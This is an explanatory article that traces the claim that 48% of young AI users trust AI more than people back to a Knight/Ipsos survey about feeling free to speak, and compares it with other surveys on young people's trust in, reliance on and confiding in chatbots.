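# The claim that 48% of young AI users trust AI more than people (October 2026)

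## Where does the 48% figure come from, and what does it measure?

An October 2026 blog post said that 48% of young AI users trust AI more than the humans in their lives. But according to the survey finding given later in the post, the 48% are high school students who had used AI chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that answer messages in ordinary language) and said they felt freer speaking to a chatbot than to the people they know. The post does not report whether the students believe the chatbots' answers.

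The finding comes from research on free speech by Ipsos, a polling company, and the Knight Foundation, an American charity that funds journalism, the arts and local communities. Either version of the claim would describe many people, since a majority of American teenagers use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the two versions should worry a parent for different reasons. If teenagers trust a chatbot's answers over a doctor's, the danger is that the answers are wrong. A parent whose child only finds the chatbot easier to talk to would want to know why people are harder to talk to, and who else can read the conversation.

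### From the survey to the headline

Knight Foundation's *Future of the First Amendment 2022* was the eighth in a series of national high school surveys that began in 2004. Kenneth Dautrich of the Stats Group, a research firm, surveyed 10,098 students and 672 teachers about the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech, the press, religion, assembly and petition. Knight has also run a separate series of surveys of college students since 2016.

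On Tuesday 13 October 2026, Knight and Ipsos published two reports, one on young adults and one on high school students. The young adult report, Ipsos' *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026), is based on a spring survey of 1,051 Americans aged 18 to 29, plus additional college students. Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) is a one-minute overview introducing both reports. Its main message is that young people value free speech but doubt they can exercise it without consequences. It mentions chatbots in half a sentence, as one of the places where young people feel most free, and does not include the 48% figure or the word "trust".

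*Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) introduced the word "trust" later the same day. It was a "notable links" post on Ben Werdmuller's independent blog about technology, democracy and society, and it recommended the overview and added a few paragraphs of comment. In the body of the post, Werdmuller describes the finding as one about speaking, limits it to high-school-aged respondents who had used chatbots, and adds that people from low-income backgrounds felt this more than most. The post links only to the overview, so the number presumably comes from the high school report that the overview links to. Werdmuller's post is the source for the 48% here, and it paraphrases the question without giving the exact wording or the answer options.

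What the 48% means depends on which answers Ipsos offered. Suppose a student feels equally free with a chatbot and with friends. If Ipsos offered a middle answer, that student took it, and the 48% are people who notice a real difference. If Ipsos offered only two sides, the student had to pick one, and some of the 48% may be close to indifferent. If Ipsos asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, the 48% may include some who tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The remaining 52% may feel freer with people, feel no difference, or have given no answer.

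However it is worded, a comparison of this kind shows which option a student ranks higher, but not by how much. A student who would rate talking to people nine out of ten for freedom and talking to a chatbot ten counts toward the 48%, and so does one who would rate them one and ten. The first has very little to complain about, but the second may have nobody to talk to. Telling them apart would require separate ratings for each kind of listener.

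### What changed on the way

The post, a single short page, condenses the claim twice, first in the line under the headline and again in the headline.

| | Body of the post | Line under the headline | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | High-school-aged respondents who had used AI chatbots | Young people who use AI | Young people |
| How many | 48% | 48% | No figure |
| What they reported | Feeling freer to speak | Trust | Trust |
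| Compared with | The people in their lives | The humans in their lives | The people in their lives |

The change from "freer to speak" to "trust" is the most misleading. Public arguments about trusting AI are almost always about whether its output is right, so a reader who sees the word without explanation will assume that teenagers believe chatbots over their parents and teachers. In the body of the piece, Werdmuller worries instead that these conversations feel private when the companies behind the chatbots may be able to analyse them and train on them. That concern would be just as serious if every answer the chatbot gave were correct.

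High school students also became "young people", which most readers will take to include people in their twenties. Knight and Ipsos surveyed that older group separately, and the 48% does not describe them. The report on young adults, Knight Foundation's *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026), found that few of the 18- to 29-year-olds support unrestricted access to AI tools and that they put a high priority on the privacy of their personal data. They also do not think the First Amendment should protect AI-generated content. These are mostly opinions about policy, and a person can want AI restricted and still believe its answers to factual questions. But they sound wary enough that it would be odd to summarise the research by saying that young people trust AI.

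The base, meaning the group of respondents from which a pollster calculates a percentage, changed at the same time. "Had used AI chatbots" includes a student who tried one once, while "use AI" suggests habitual use of a much wider class of software. The headline omits both the condition and the number, so a reader can't tell that the finding covers slightly less than half of the chatbot users in one age group.

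The third change is easier to miss because both versions use nearly the same words, "the people in their lives". The body compares AI with those people only for speaking, while the headline makes the comparison general. But people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The same girl might find it easier to try out a political opinion on a chatbot, ask her mother about a rash, and rely on a friend to get her home from a party. To say that she trusts AI more than people, she would have to weigh all of these together, and nobody reports having asked respondents to do that.

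The shortened version is also the one likely to spread. Werdmuller's page is set up to use the headline and the line beneath it as the preview text when someone shares the link on social media. That text uses the word "trust" twice and omits the phrase "free to speak".

### Speaking freely, trusting answers, confiding

It helps to fix three terms, since surveys about teenagers and chatbots measure all of them and news reports tend to run them together.

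- **Feeling free to speak** is expecting to be able to say what one thinks without bad consequences.
- **Trust in answers** is believing that what a source says is correct.
- **Confiding** is telling someone or something private thoughts, feelings or facts. Researchers call it self-disclosure.

As Werdmuller describes the question, someone could well be in the 48% without trusting a chatbot's answers or confiding in it. For example, a sixteen-year-old preparing for a classroom debate on immigration might try out an argument on a chatbot that he would never risk in front of the class, because the chatbot won't laugh at him or bring it up again. He feels free to speak, though he isn't sharing anything private. But last month the chatbot cited a court case that didn't exist, so he now looks up every figure it gives him, and he would say no if asked whether he trusts its answers.

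His sister, by contrast, copies the chatbot's chemistry answers into her homework without checking them, but she would never tell it how she feels, because she assumes the company keeps everything.

Pollsters get differing results when they ask about these things separately. In September, a few weeks before the Knight figure, Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking* (2026) reported a similar percentage from another survey. That survey did measure trust, but only for fact-checking. The two figures are easy to confuse because both are near 50%, concern young people and AI, and date from the same autumn.

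The nearest measure of confiding comes from Pew's survey of 1,458 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues reported that 12% had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice, and 16% to have casual conversations. Those are percentages of all teenagers, while the 48% is a percentage of chatbot users. As a rough adjustment, more than half of teenagers use chatbots, so 12% of all teenagers is at most 24% of users, which is half of 48%. The surveys are several months apart, and someone can confide in a chatbot without asking for support. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many teenagers feel freer with a chatbot but have never taken their troubles to one.

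Enjoying a conversation with AI is also different from trusting it. CBS News reported a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media, in which 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as talking with real friends. An AI companion is a chatbot that its makers designed, or its users have adopted, for friendship, romance or emotional support. A conversation may be satisfying because it is free, flattering or just available late at night.

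Werdmuller's use of the word "trust" has some justification. People say "I trust her" when they mean "I can tell her anything", and in that sense someone who speaks more freely to a chatbot than to people is treating it as the safer listener. The objection would be much weaker if the headline had been about trusting AI *with* something.

I think even that reading lacks evidence, because people also speak freely to diaries, dogs and strangers on trains.

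That only requires a person to expect that nothing unpleasant will follow, not to believe in the listener's loyalty or good judgment. A teenager can expect this of a chatbot even if they don't know how the company handles the transcript, or know and don't care.

Even within the Knight research, answers to similar questions moved in opposite directions. *Survey* (Palmer, 2026), an article on the college results for the news site Inside Higher Ed, reports that only 37% of college students now consider free speech secure, down from 73% in 2016. Yet over part of that period, students' experience on campus improved slightly, with 57% feeling that the campus climate discouraged them from speaking their minds, down from 65% in 2021. John Sands, a vice president at Knight, warned Palmer against drawing firm conclusions from these data alone, and the reasons for the difference are unknown. But if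 answers to such similar questions can diverge, an answer about speaking is a poor substitute for an answer about trust.

### Home, chatbots and the classroom

The overview's half-sentence on chatbots is part of a ranking of places, and the rest of the ranking doesn't fit well with the headline. According to Knight Foundation, young people in all the groups surveyed feel most free in personal and private settings, such as home and, "increasingly", AI chatbots. They feel least free in classrooms and workplaces, which are supposed to be places for open exchange. The overview gives no percentages for any of these settings, and no earlier figure to show how fast chatbots have been gaining.

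For most high school students, "the people in their lives" could refer in large part to the parents and siblings they live with. If home ranks with chatbots at the top, then the main divide in these results is between private and public settings, both of which include people, rather than between AI and everyone else, as in the headline.

Several things could explain why 48% of the chatbot users feel freer with the chatbot than with people even though home ranks high overall, and more than one may be true. "The people in their lives" includes classmates and teachers, so some students may have been comparing the chatbot with the classroom. Others may feel very free at home and slightly freer with a chatbot. The two results may also describe different students, since home can rank high overall while many teenagers live in homes where they have to watch what they say. That last possibility is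 the most concerning, and an overall ranking would hide it. Separate comparisons with parents, friends and teachers would help a lot in telling these explanations apart.

Some place has to rank last, so "least free" need not mean that students are silenced there. In Knight Foundation's *High school students support free speech and are comfortable disagreeing in class* (2022), more than half of the students were comfortable disagreeing with their teachers and with other students during lessons. Those answers are four years old and predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how students feel in classrooms now.

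Werdmuller notes that white and wealthier respondents feel more able to speak without consequences, while only 28% of Black respondents feel that way. Ipsos likewise found that some young adults, particularly Black and Hispanic ones, struggle to exercise their free speech rights without consequences. Yet nearly two-thirds of young adults have never faced repercussions for expressing their views, and among those who have, the most common one was being blocked or unfollowed on social media. Many young adults therefore feel unfree in some places because of consequences they expect but have never faced, and chatbots may appeal to them because they don't expect those consequences there.

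Werdmuller ends the post by saying it is sad that young people don't feel they can speak and share with each other. That remark fits the ranking of places far better than the headline does, because the lowest-ranked settings are the ones where young people spend the day among classmates and colleagues, and the family kitchen is near the top.

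## How exact is the figure, and whom does it describe?

Neither Werdmuller nor Knight Foundation, in its overview of the two reports, says how many students Ipsos surveyed, how it found them or how many had used a chatbot. Readers need these details to judge how exact the 48% is. Both also leave out the high school survey's dates, weighting and margin of error, the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled.

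The details that are easy to find are from the other survey, which covered different people, so they can't be used to judge how precise the 48% is. Between 23 March and 7 April 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,051 Americans aged 18 to 29 through its KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. It added 493 undergraduates aged 18 to 24 so that it could report on college students separately. Ipsos counts 1,100 college students in all, 391 of them from the main sample. Those 391 and the 493 added undergraduates make 884. The other 216 may come from panel members' households, since Ipsos also asked members whether anyone else at home was 18 to 24.

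The previous high school survey doesn't help much in estimating the margin of error either. The Stats Group ran it by questionnaire from November 2021 to February 2022. The Washington Times (2022) gave its margin as one percentage point, which is small because the sample had more than 10,000 students. Ipsos's recent surveys for Knight have been much smaller, so the 48% probably has a margin of several points.

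### Probability panels and opt-in samples

How a pollster recruits people matters as much as how many it recruits. For a probability panel, the pollster doesn't accept volunteers. It picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection. In a methodology statement for another client, Ipsos (2026) says it originally recruited KnowledgePanel members by dialling random telephone numbers. In 2009, as more households gave up their landlines, it switched to drawing addresses from the US Postal Service's delivery list, which also made it easier to reach young adults and minorities.

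People join an opt-in panel by signing up, often in return for small rewards. The pollster can then weight the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the country in age, sex, race and so on. But weighting corrects only for characteristics the pollster has measured. Suppose teenagers who fill in online surveys for pocket money are also unusually comfortable typing to software. An opt-in sample of any size would then overstate how many teenagers feel freer with a chatbot, even if it had the right number of girls and boys from every state.

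Minors are harder to recruit than adults because pollsters need a parent's permission. For Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of teenagers, Ipsos recruited them through parents who were already on its KnowledgePanel. The American Press Institute describes a similar method for a February 2026 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. The research organisation NORC had built its panel from randomly selected households, using a list that covers about 97% of the US household population. Parents or guardians gave consent.

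Ipsos may have recruited Knight's high school students in the same way, though for Knight Foundation's 2024 survey of college students it used a second panel, YouthPulse, as well as KnowledgePanel. If it did recruit through parents, teenagers who get on badly with their parents may have been less likely to take part. They may also be the most likely to feel freer with a chatbot. If both are true, the actual figure would be somewhat higher than 48%.

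### From chatbot users to all students

The 48% leaves out students who had never used a chatbot. To turn it into a share of all students, one multiplies it by the share who had. The right number for this is the high school survey's own, but other surveys allow a rough estimate. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), usage in that wider age group is a little under 67%. Taking 64% as an illustration:

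0.64 × 0.48 ≈ 0.31

About 31 in every 100 students would have used a chatbot and feel freer with it than with people. Another 33 would have used one without giving that answer, and the remaining 36 would not be in the figure.

High school students probably use chatbots more than that, because "tweens" are younger children. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, put the share at four in five among teenagers, which would raise the result to 38% of all students. A reasonable guess therefore seems to be between three and four in ten, provided that each survey counts the same people as users, including those who tried a chatbot only once.

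The 48% is also hard to track over time because it covers only students who use chatbots. If schools began to require chatbots for homework, for example, usage might rise from 64% to 90%. Many of the new users would be students who had avoided chatbots before, so the share of users who feel freer with them might fall from 48% to 42%. Yet the share of all students who feel that way would rise from 31% to 38% (42% of 90%).

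### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, pollsters calculate the margin of error as

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the percentage, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people it describes. The 1.96 reflects the usual 95% standard: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. For the 48%, n is the number of chatbot users, which is smaller than the number of students surveyed. If Ipsos had surveyed about 940 students and 600 of them had used a chatbot, the margin would be

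1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 600) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The true value would then probably lie between 44% and 52%. "About half" would be a fair description, but a survey of that size couldn't show whether the students who feel freer with a chatbot are a majority of users or a minority.

Weighting counts some respondents more than others, which widens the range because the result then depends more heavily on fewer people. Published margins show by how much, as in Ipsos's 2024 college survey for Knight and Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), which surveyed 1,009 teenagers and 1,092 adults about news habits.

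| Survey | Respondents | Margin from the simple formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight 2022, high school students | 10,098 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Knight 2024, all college students | 1,678 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Knight 2024, two-year colleges only | 418 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Media Insight Project 2026, teenagers and adults together | 2,101 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

(All margins are in percentage points. The third column assumes a result of 50%, where the margin is widest.)

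The Media Insight Project's margin is nearly double what the simple formula gives, and much of the difference probably comes from mixing age groups. Teenagers made up almost half of the sample but are a small part of the population, so each teenager's answers count for little in the combined result. A survey of high school students alone would not have this problem, so Knight's 2024 survey is the better comparison. Its margins are 12% to 15% wider than the simple formula gives. The same adjustment would widen the 4-point margin to about 4.5 points, giving a range of roughly 43% to 53%. The 2022 margin matches the simple formula, so it seems to leave out weighting.

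### The other 52%

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It doesn't show how many of the other 52% trusted people more, trusted both equally or gave no answer.

Skipped questions probably account for very little of the other 52%. In Knight's 2024 college survey, typically 1% to 3% of respondents skipped a question. Ties could matter a great deal, because the same 48% is consistent with either a large lead for chatbots or a slight lead for people. If 30% of the chatbot users felt equally free with both, 20% felt freer with people and 2% gave no answer, chatbots would be ahead by more than two to one. If nobody had the option of a tie and 50% chose people, people would be slightly ahead.

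### Wording and question order

Small changes in wording can greatly change answers on free speech. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg showed that 62% of Americans asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy said no. Only 46% of a comparable group said it should "forbid" them, which means the same thing.

Earlier questions in a survey can also change the answers. In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it. The share who said yes was 36% when this question came first and 73% when it followed a question about letting American reporters into a Communist country. Many people apparently felt obliged to give the other side a freedom they had just claimed for their own.

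Knight's survey is entirely about free speech, so earlier questions could have affected how students answered the one about chatbots. In 2024, Ipsos first asked college students how important various rights were to them, and then how well the First Amendment protected people like them. It next asked whether each right was secure or threatened, and how easily different groups could speak without consequences. If the high school questionnaire followed a similar order, students may have spent several minutes thinking about punishment before they reached the chatbot question. Classmates and teachers can punish a student for a remark in ways that a chatbot can't, so the earlier questions would probably push the figure up.

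Ipsos could check this by putting the chatbot question first for a random half of the students. It already splits samples for other reasons. In 2024, it asked a random half to rate how freely groups such as Muslims, Jews and Christians could speak, and asked the other half about groups such as women, men and conservatives.

### Income, race and sex

Werdmuller reports that people from low-income backgrounds felt freer with chatbots "more than most", but he gives no percentages. Suppose 150 of the 600 chatbot users came from low-income families. The margin of error for those 150 would be 8 points, or about 9 after weighting. For the gap between them and the other 450, it would be about 9 points, or between 10 and 11 after weighting. If 54% of the low-income users and 46% of the others had chosen the chatbot, chance could easily account for that 8-point difference.

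In Knight's 2024 college survey, 41% of students at two-year colleges considered freedom of speech secure, compared with 44% at four-year colleges. The margin of error for a gap between these two groups is about 6 points, so that difference may be due to chance. For freedom of religion, the shares were 50% and 59%, and that 9-point gap is probably real.

Werdmuller doesn't break down the 48% by race or sex. His 28% figure for Black respondents is about speaking without consequences, not about chatbots, and he doesn't say which of the two surveys it comes from.

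Earlier research suggests both would be worth checking. In its 2022 high school survey, Knight Foundation found that students from racial minorities, women and non-binary students were less likely than white and male students to feel that the First Amendment protected them. Someone who feels poorly protected by the law might prefer to talk to a chatbot, but they might equally feel safest with friends in the same position. The groups also get small quickly. If only 20 of the chatbot users were Black girls from low-income families, the margin of error for them would be about 22 points, which is too wide to be useful.

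Young adults also rank chatbots among the places where they feel most free, but Knight's overview doesn't give the share who feel freer with a chatbot than with people. Knight Foundation has put the full data from the young adult survey online, so researchers can break down the answers to the questions it asked.

### Trend and cause

A single survey can't show a trend. Trust in chatbots may well be growing, as Knight's overview suggests, but showing this would require asking similar samples the same question at least twice.

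Even Knight's long-running questions are hard to compare across years. Until 2019, its college surveys described the right to petition as presenting requests to the government "without fear of punishment". Knight then dropped that explanation, and the share of students who considered the right secure fell from 63% in 2019 to 55% in 2021. Confidence in free speech fell further over the same two years, from 59% to 47%. Some of the decline for the right to petition was therefore probably real, but the change in wording makes it impossible to say how much.

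Causes are even harder to establish. John Sands of Knight told Palmer, about the college results, that surveys "measure a moment in time", and that applies here too. A boy who turned to a chatbot because his friends mocked him would give Ipsos the same answer as a boy who had good friends but found them hard work after a year of talking to a chatbot that never interrupts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow students from before they started using chatbots and see whether the trouble with people came first.

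## Do young people trust AI more than people when surveys ask about trust?

Nearly half of young people in England trust AI more than people for checking facts. On most other matters that pollsters have asked about, young people trust humans more. American teenagers are more likely to think AI would be worse than doctors at diagnosing an illness than to think it would be better, and most British teenagers would go to their parents about an online bully. But few surveys have asked young people to choose between AI and a particular person.

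### Checking a fact

In September 2026, Sir Anthony Seldon, a historian and former headmaster, and Tim Bunting, a venture capitalist, published *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*, a report in which they urge schools in England to embrace AI. For the report, Public First, a think tank that also runs polls, surveyed more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in August. Of these, 47% trusted AI over a human to check a fact, according to BriefTea's *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts*, a sixty-word news summary. Black Country Radio rounded this to "nearly half" and added that young men were even more likely to choose AI, but didn't say by how much.

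This is trust in answers, and it is the best available support for the claim that young people trust AI more than humans. But neither account gives the wording of the question, and the meaning of the result depends on whom respondents pictured as "a human". A fifteen-year-old who wants to know when the Berlin Wall fell would be sensible to ask a chatbot rather than a stranger on the bus, just as her grandparents would have used an encyclopaedia. Choosing the chatbot over her history teacher would show much more trust in AI. Respondents probably pictured different people, so the 47% combines different comparisons.

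As with the 48%, the answer options matter. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. In that case, 3% said they would rely on AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. If Quinnipiac had left out "both" and a little over half of that 81% had picked AI, the share choosing AI would have risen from 3% to 47%. So if Public First offered no such option, its 47% may include many people who would ask a chatbot and then a teacher.

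The news accounts don't explain how Public First found its respondents, but its earlier polls suggest a likely method. Walkden (2025), in *New Polling for The King's Trust*, describes an anonymous online survey of 2,005 people aged 16 to 25. Public First's *New Polling for Maths Horizons on Financial Literacy* covers more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 30, whose responses the pollsters weighted by age, gender, region and social grade, a British classification of households by occupation. Neither report mentions random selection. If the August survey used the same method, the simple formula's margin of error of about 1.5 points would leave out any bias from relying on volunteers.

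Seldon and Bunting also argue for policy changes. Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026) summarises their ten-point plan, under which inspectors would downgrade schools that lack an effective AI strategy. A high figure for trust in AI helps them argue that schools are falling behind their pupils. In the passage that Black Country Radio quotes, they write that "young people are placing their trust in AI", without mentioning facts. The report itself was therefore the first to widen the claim from one task to trust in general.

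Other results from the same survey are weaker evidence that pupils have stopped believing their teachers. Only 9% thought schools and universities were preparing them very well for a future with AI, and 38% thought they were better at using AI than their teachers. These are opinions about how well teachers understand a new technology, and a pupil could hold both and still trust a chemistry teacher on chemistry. About two-thirds even thought schools and universities should be the ones to teach them to use AI.

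### How the 47% gets mixed up with the 48%

Foreign newsrooms published almost the same sentence about the English survey three weeks before Werdmuller wrote that young people trust AI more than the people in their lives. The Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber published *Gençlerin neredeyse yarısı yapay zekaya insanlardan daha fazla güveniyor* ("Almost half of young people trust AI more than people") on 23 September. The next day, Emarat Al Youm in the United Arab Emirates published *نصف الشباب يثقون في الذكاء الاصطناعي أكثر من ثقتهم في البشر* (2026), whose headline rounds the figure up to half. Both headlines omit that the figure is about checking information, but both summaries include it.

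These stories describe a different survey in a different country, which asked about facts rather than speaking freely. A careful reader who searched for confirmation of Werdmuller's headline would have found them and might have concluded that several newsrooms had reported the same result.

The two numbers are close partly by coincidence, because they are shares of different groups. The 47% appears to be a share of all the young people in the English survey, while Knight's 48% is a share of chatbot users. About 87% of the English respondents had used an AI tool. If everyone who preferred AI for facts was a user, the share among users would be 0.47 / 0.87, or about 54%. Knight's American figure can likewise be converted to a share of all young people, using the estimates of chatbot use given earlier.

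| | Share of all | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| England, ages 11 to 24: trust AI over a human to check a fact | 47% | Up to 54% |
| US, high school students: feel freer speaking to a chatbot than to people | About 31% to 38% | 48% |

When both figures are calculated for the same group, they differ by at least nine points among all young people and by up to six points among young AI users.

### Comparing AI with professionals

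In the autumn of 2025, Pew asked American teenagers whether today's AI would do six tasks better or worse than people whose job it is to do them (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). This wording is more specific than the vague "human".

| Task | AI better | About the same | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a skill | 34% | 24% | 26% |
| Provide customer service | 32% | 18% | 33% |
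| Make a medical diagnosis | 22% | 14% | 38% |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Write a song | 21% | 23% | 37% |
| Make a hiring decision | 15% | 14% | 47% |

(Percentages of all US teenagers aged 13 to 17. The remainder were unsure or gave no answer.)

At most 34% of teenagers chose AI for any task, and it led only on teaching. Part of the difference from the English 47% must come from the comparison, since a doctor is much harder to outrank than "a human". The option of being unsure may also explain some of the difference, as between 16% and 25% of teenagers chose it for each task.

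Teaching, the exception, is probably the job on this list that teenagers have most often seen AI do. More than half had used a chatbot for schoolwork. About a quarter of all teenagers had found chatbots extremely or very helpful for it, and only 3% had found them of little or no help. Very few have probably seen AI choose between job applicants, the task they trust it with least. Confidence in AI may therefore spread to other tasks as teenagers try them, and the survey is now more than a year old.

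Even so, judging who does a job better is only part of trust. A boy may be sure that a doctor would diagnose his rash more accurately but still ask a chatbot because it is midnight and the chatbot is free.

People can also trust AI while knowing that it makes mistakes. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) covers research by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, on people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. In this group, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. But 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. If both percentages describe the same people, at least 29% trusted AI tools while knowing this, since 56 and 73 add up to 29 more than 100. For them, trusting AI seems to mean finding it good enough to use.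 The regulator compared AI with media, however, so the research can't show whether a 25-year-old would trust a chatbot over her father or a financial adviser.

People who know that AI makes errors don't always check for them. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a project of The Policy Institute at King's College London, included a survey of 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April. The vast majority had found problems in AI-generated work, but fewer than half regularly checked it, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026). Students who hand in unchecked AI answers are relying on them, regardless of what they say about trust in a survey.

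### Distrust of the people in charge

TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, published in August 2026, reports a survey that seems to contradict the English result. CNBC, a business news channel, and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine leading figures in AI to act responsibly with it. A majority distrusted each of the nine, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company. Around 70% distrusted Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

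These answers concern the motives and judgment of executives. Someone can think Altman is reckless and still believe ChatGPT's answer about the boiling point of ethanol. TechRadar also gives no figures for politicians or for executives in other industries, so it is hard to tell how much of the distrust is about AI.

Of the respondents, 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on their careers, and only 10% expected it to help. People who fear that AI will take their work presumably think it can do the work, or at least that employers will think so. Their pessimism about AI's effects is therefore not necessarily a sign of distrust, and they may have a fairly high opinion of its answers.

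The survey also doesn't measure a decline in trust. TechRadar's headline says distrust is growing, but the article includes no earlier result for comparison. The finding still weakens the broad claim that young people trust AI, because chatbot users rely on the company as well as on the answers. The company decides how the chatbot behaves and what happens to their conversations.

### Parents, friends and companions

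Google's Future Report, published on 16 November 2026, covers more than 6,000 British teenagers. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that over 80% would turn to their parents about problems such as cyberbullying or privacy. Rojas doesn't list the other options or say whether teenagers could choose more than one, so some of these teenagers may also ask a chatbot.

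Parents have an obvious advantage over chatbots in dealing with cyberbullying because they can ring the school or the other child's family, whereas a chatbot can only suggest that someone does. Teenagers may therefore turn to a parent because they trust the parent to be willing and able to help, without necessarily trusting the parent's knowledge. In the same survey, 26% of older teenagers worried that their parents couldn't recognise AI or fake content, but presumably many of them would still go to those parents about a bully.

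Google has an interest in results like these. It makes the Gemini chatbot, owns YouTube and supplies AI learning tools to schools, and it released the findings with new resources for classrooms and homes. Governments might restrict its products, so it helps Google if teenagers appear thoughtful and their parents involved. The claim that 77% always or often stop to consider whether they can trust what they find online deserves particular caution, because almost everyone can tell which answer makes them look better.

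*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes an independent poll in which the polling company Survation interviewed 2,087 teenagers for the BBC. Two-thirds weren't worried about AI and 28% were, which fits Google's description of an optimistic generation. Survation found lower use than Google did, however. In its poll, 60% currently used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material on request), while about two-thirds of Google's respondents used AI at least a couple of times a week. Google may have reached keener users, or its respondents may have counted more things as AI.

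Neither poll asked teenagers whether they would rather confide in AI than in people. The closest question comes from the *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) by the British charity Childnet. The report draws on a survey of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17, which the polling company Opinium carried out in November 2025 and weighted to match the country. As Rojas reports it, 14% had used AI to discuss things they couldn't talk about with anyone else. For those children, AI had come ahead of everyone in their lives on those subjects.

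In the same research, 41% thought that their peers relied heavily on AI for emotional support or help with emotional issues. The gap is large, though the two questions aren't identical. Teenagers may be overestimating what others do after reading about it or hearing a few stories, or they may be more willing to report the habit in others than in themselves, in which case the true share would be above 14%.

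Young people's use of chatbots gives a similar impression. In Pew's survey, 57% of American teenagers had used one to look for information, nearly five times as many as had used one for emotional support or advice. Gallup, the American polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital found much more personal use in their survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

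But about 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the 33% with an AI companion must also have had such a friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% had an AI companion, nearly four-fifths of the young people with AI companions (26 of the 33 percentage points) would still have a strong in-person friendship.

Most of them didn't rate their AI companions highly, either. In most countries, a medium rating was more common than a high or a low one. The share who called the relationship high quality ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. Gallup's researchers advised caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friendships, because young people may expect different things from each. For example, someone might rate a chatbot highly as a companion because it is always available and makes no demands, but not rely on it in a crisis.

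The study did look directly at trust in people. Young people who had no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship Gallup examined, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, country and the quality of the relationship with parents. The study doesn't show whether those young people trusted AI instead, but they would be a good group to ask about it.

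### Are adults any different?

Many adults rely on chatbots too. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report on a survey of 1,505 American adults that Elon University carried out in May. Among the 1,163 who used chatbots or similar tools, 73% followed AI's recommendations at least sometimes, and 56% thought AI models were smarter than themselves. Almost half had used AI to help manage a medical condition, and 29% to help make a major financial decision. Rainie and Anderson also write that chatbots had given users better advice than they might have had from family or friends, but their summary gives no percentage for this.

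Yet two-thirds of the same people cross-checked AI's answers against other kinds of source, and 51% had stopped using a particular chatbot because it was inaccurate or performed poorly. Among adults, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. This survey supports a headline that middle-aged people trust AI more than their friends about as well as the Knight research supports one about teenagers.

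None of this rules out a difference between generations. Rainie and Anderson's summary gives a separate figure for young adults only on building one's own AI agent, which 36% of users aged 18 to 29 had done, compared with 20% of all users. It has no age breakdown for following advice or checking it, so young adults could be well above the 73% or no different from older users.

The adults' 66% for cross-checking can't fill the gap because it isn't directly comparable with the figure for British students, fewer than half of whom regularly check. An adult who once looked up a surprising claim might truthfully report that she cross-checks, while a student who does so every few weeks might not call that regular. The surveys also come from different countries, and students may use AI for quite different work.

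British surveys of all ages suggest that doubts about AI are widespread. The government's science and technology department, DSIT, found that 74% of people aged 16 and over were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. This is close to the 73% of young investors who knew it could be, though knowing about a fault is different from being concerned about it. Distrust of the industry also extends beyond the young. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

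### Which kinds of trust the surveys support

The evidence that young people trust AI more than people is strongest for answers to factual questions, when the alternative is an unspecified human. It is weaker when the alternative is a professional, except for teachers. Only a minority seem to tell AI things they can't tell anyone else, and teenagers mostly want to turn to their parents when something goes wrong online. Young American adults have little trust in the people who run AI companies.

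| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Seldon and Bunting, August 2026 | Over 4,000 in England, aged 11 to 24 | Trusting AI over a human to check a fact | 47% would |
| Pew, September to October 2025 | 1,458 in the US, aged 13 to 17 | AI compared with people who diagnose illness for a living | 22% AI better, 38% AI worse |
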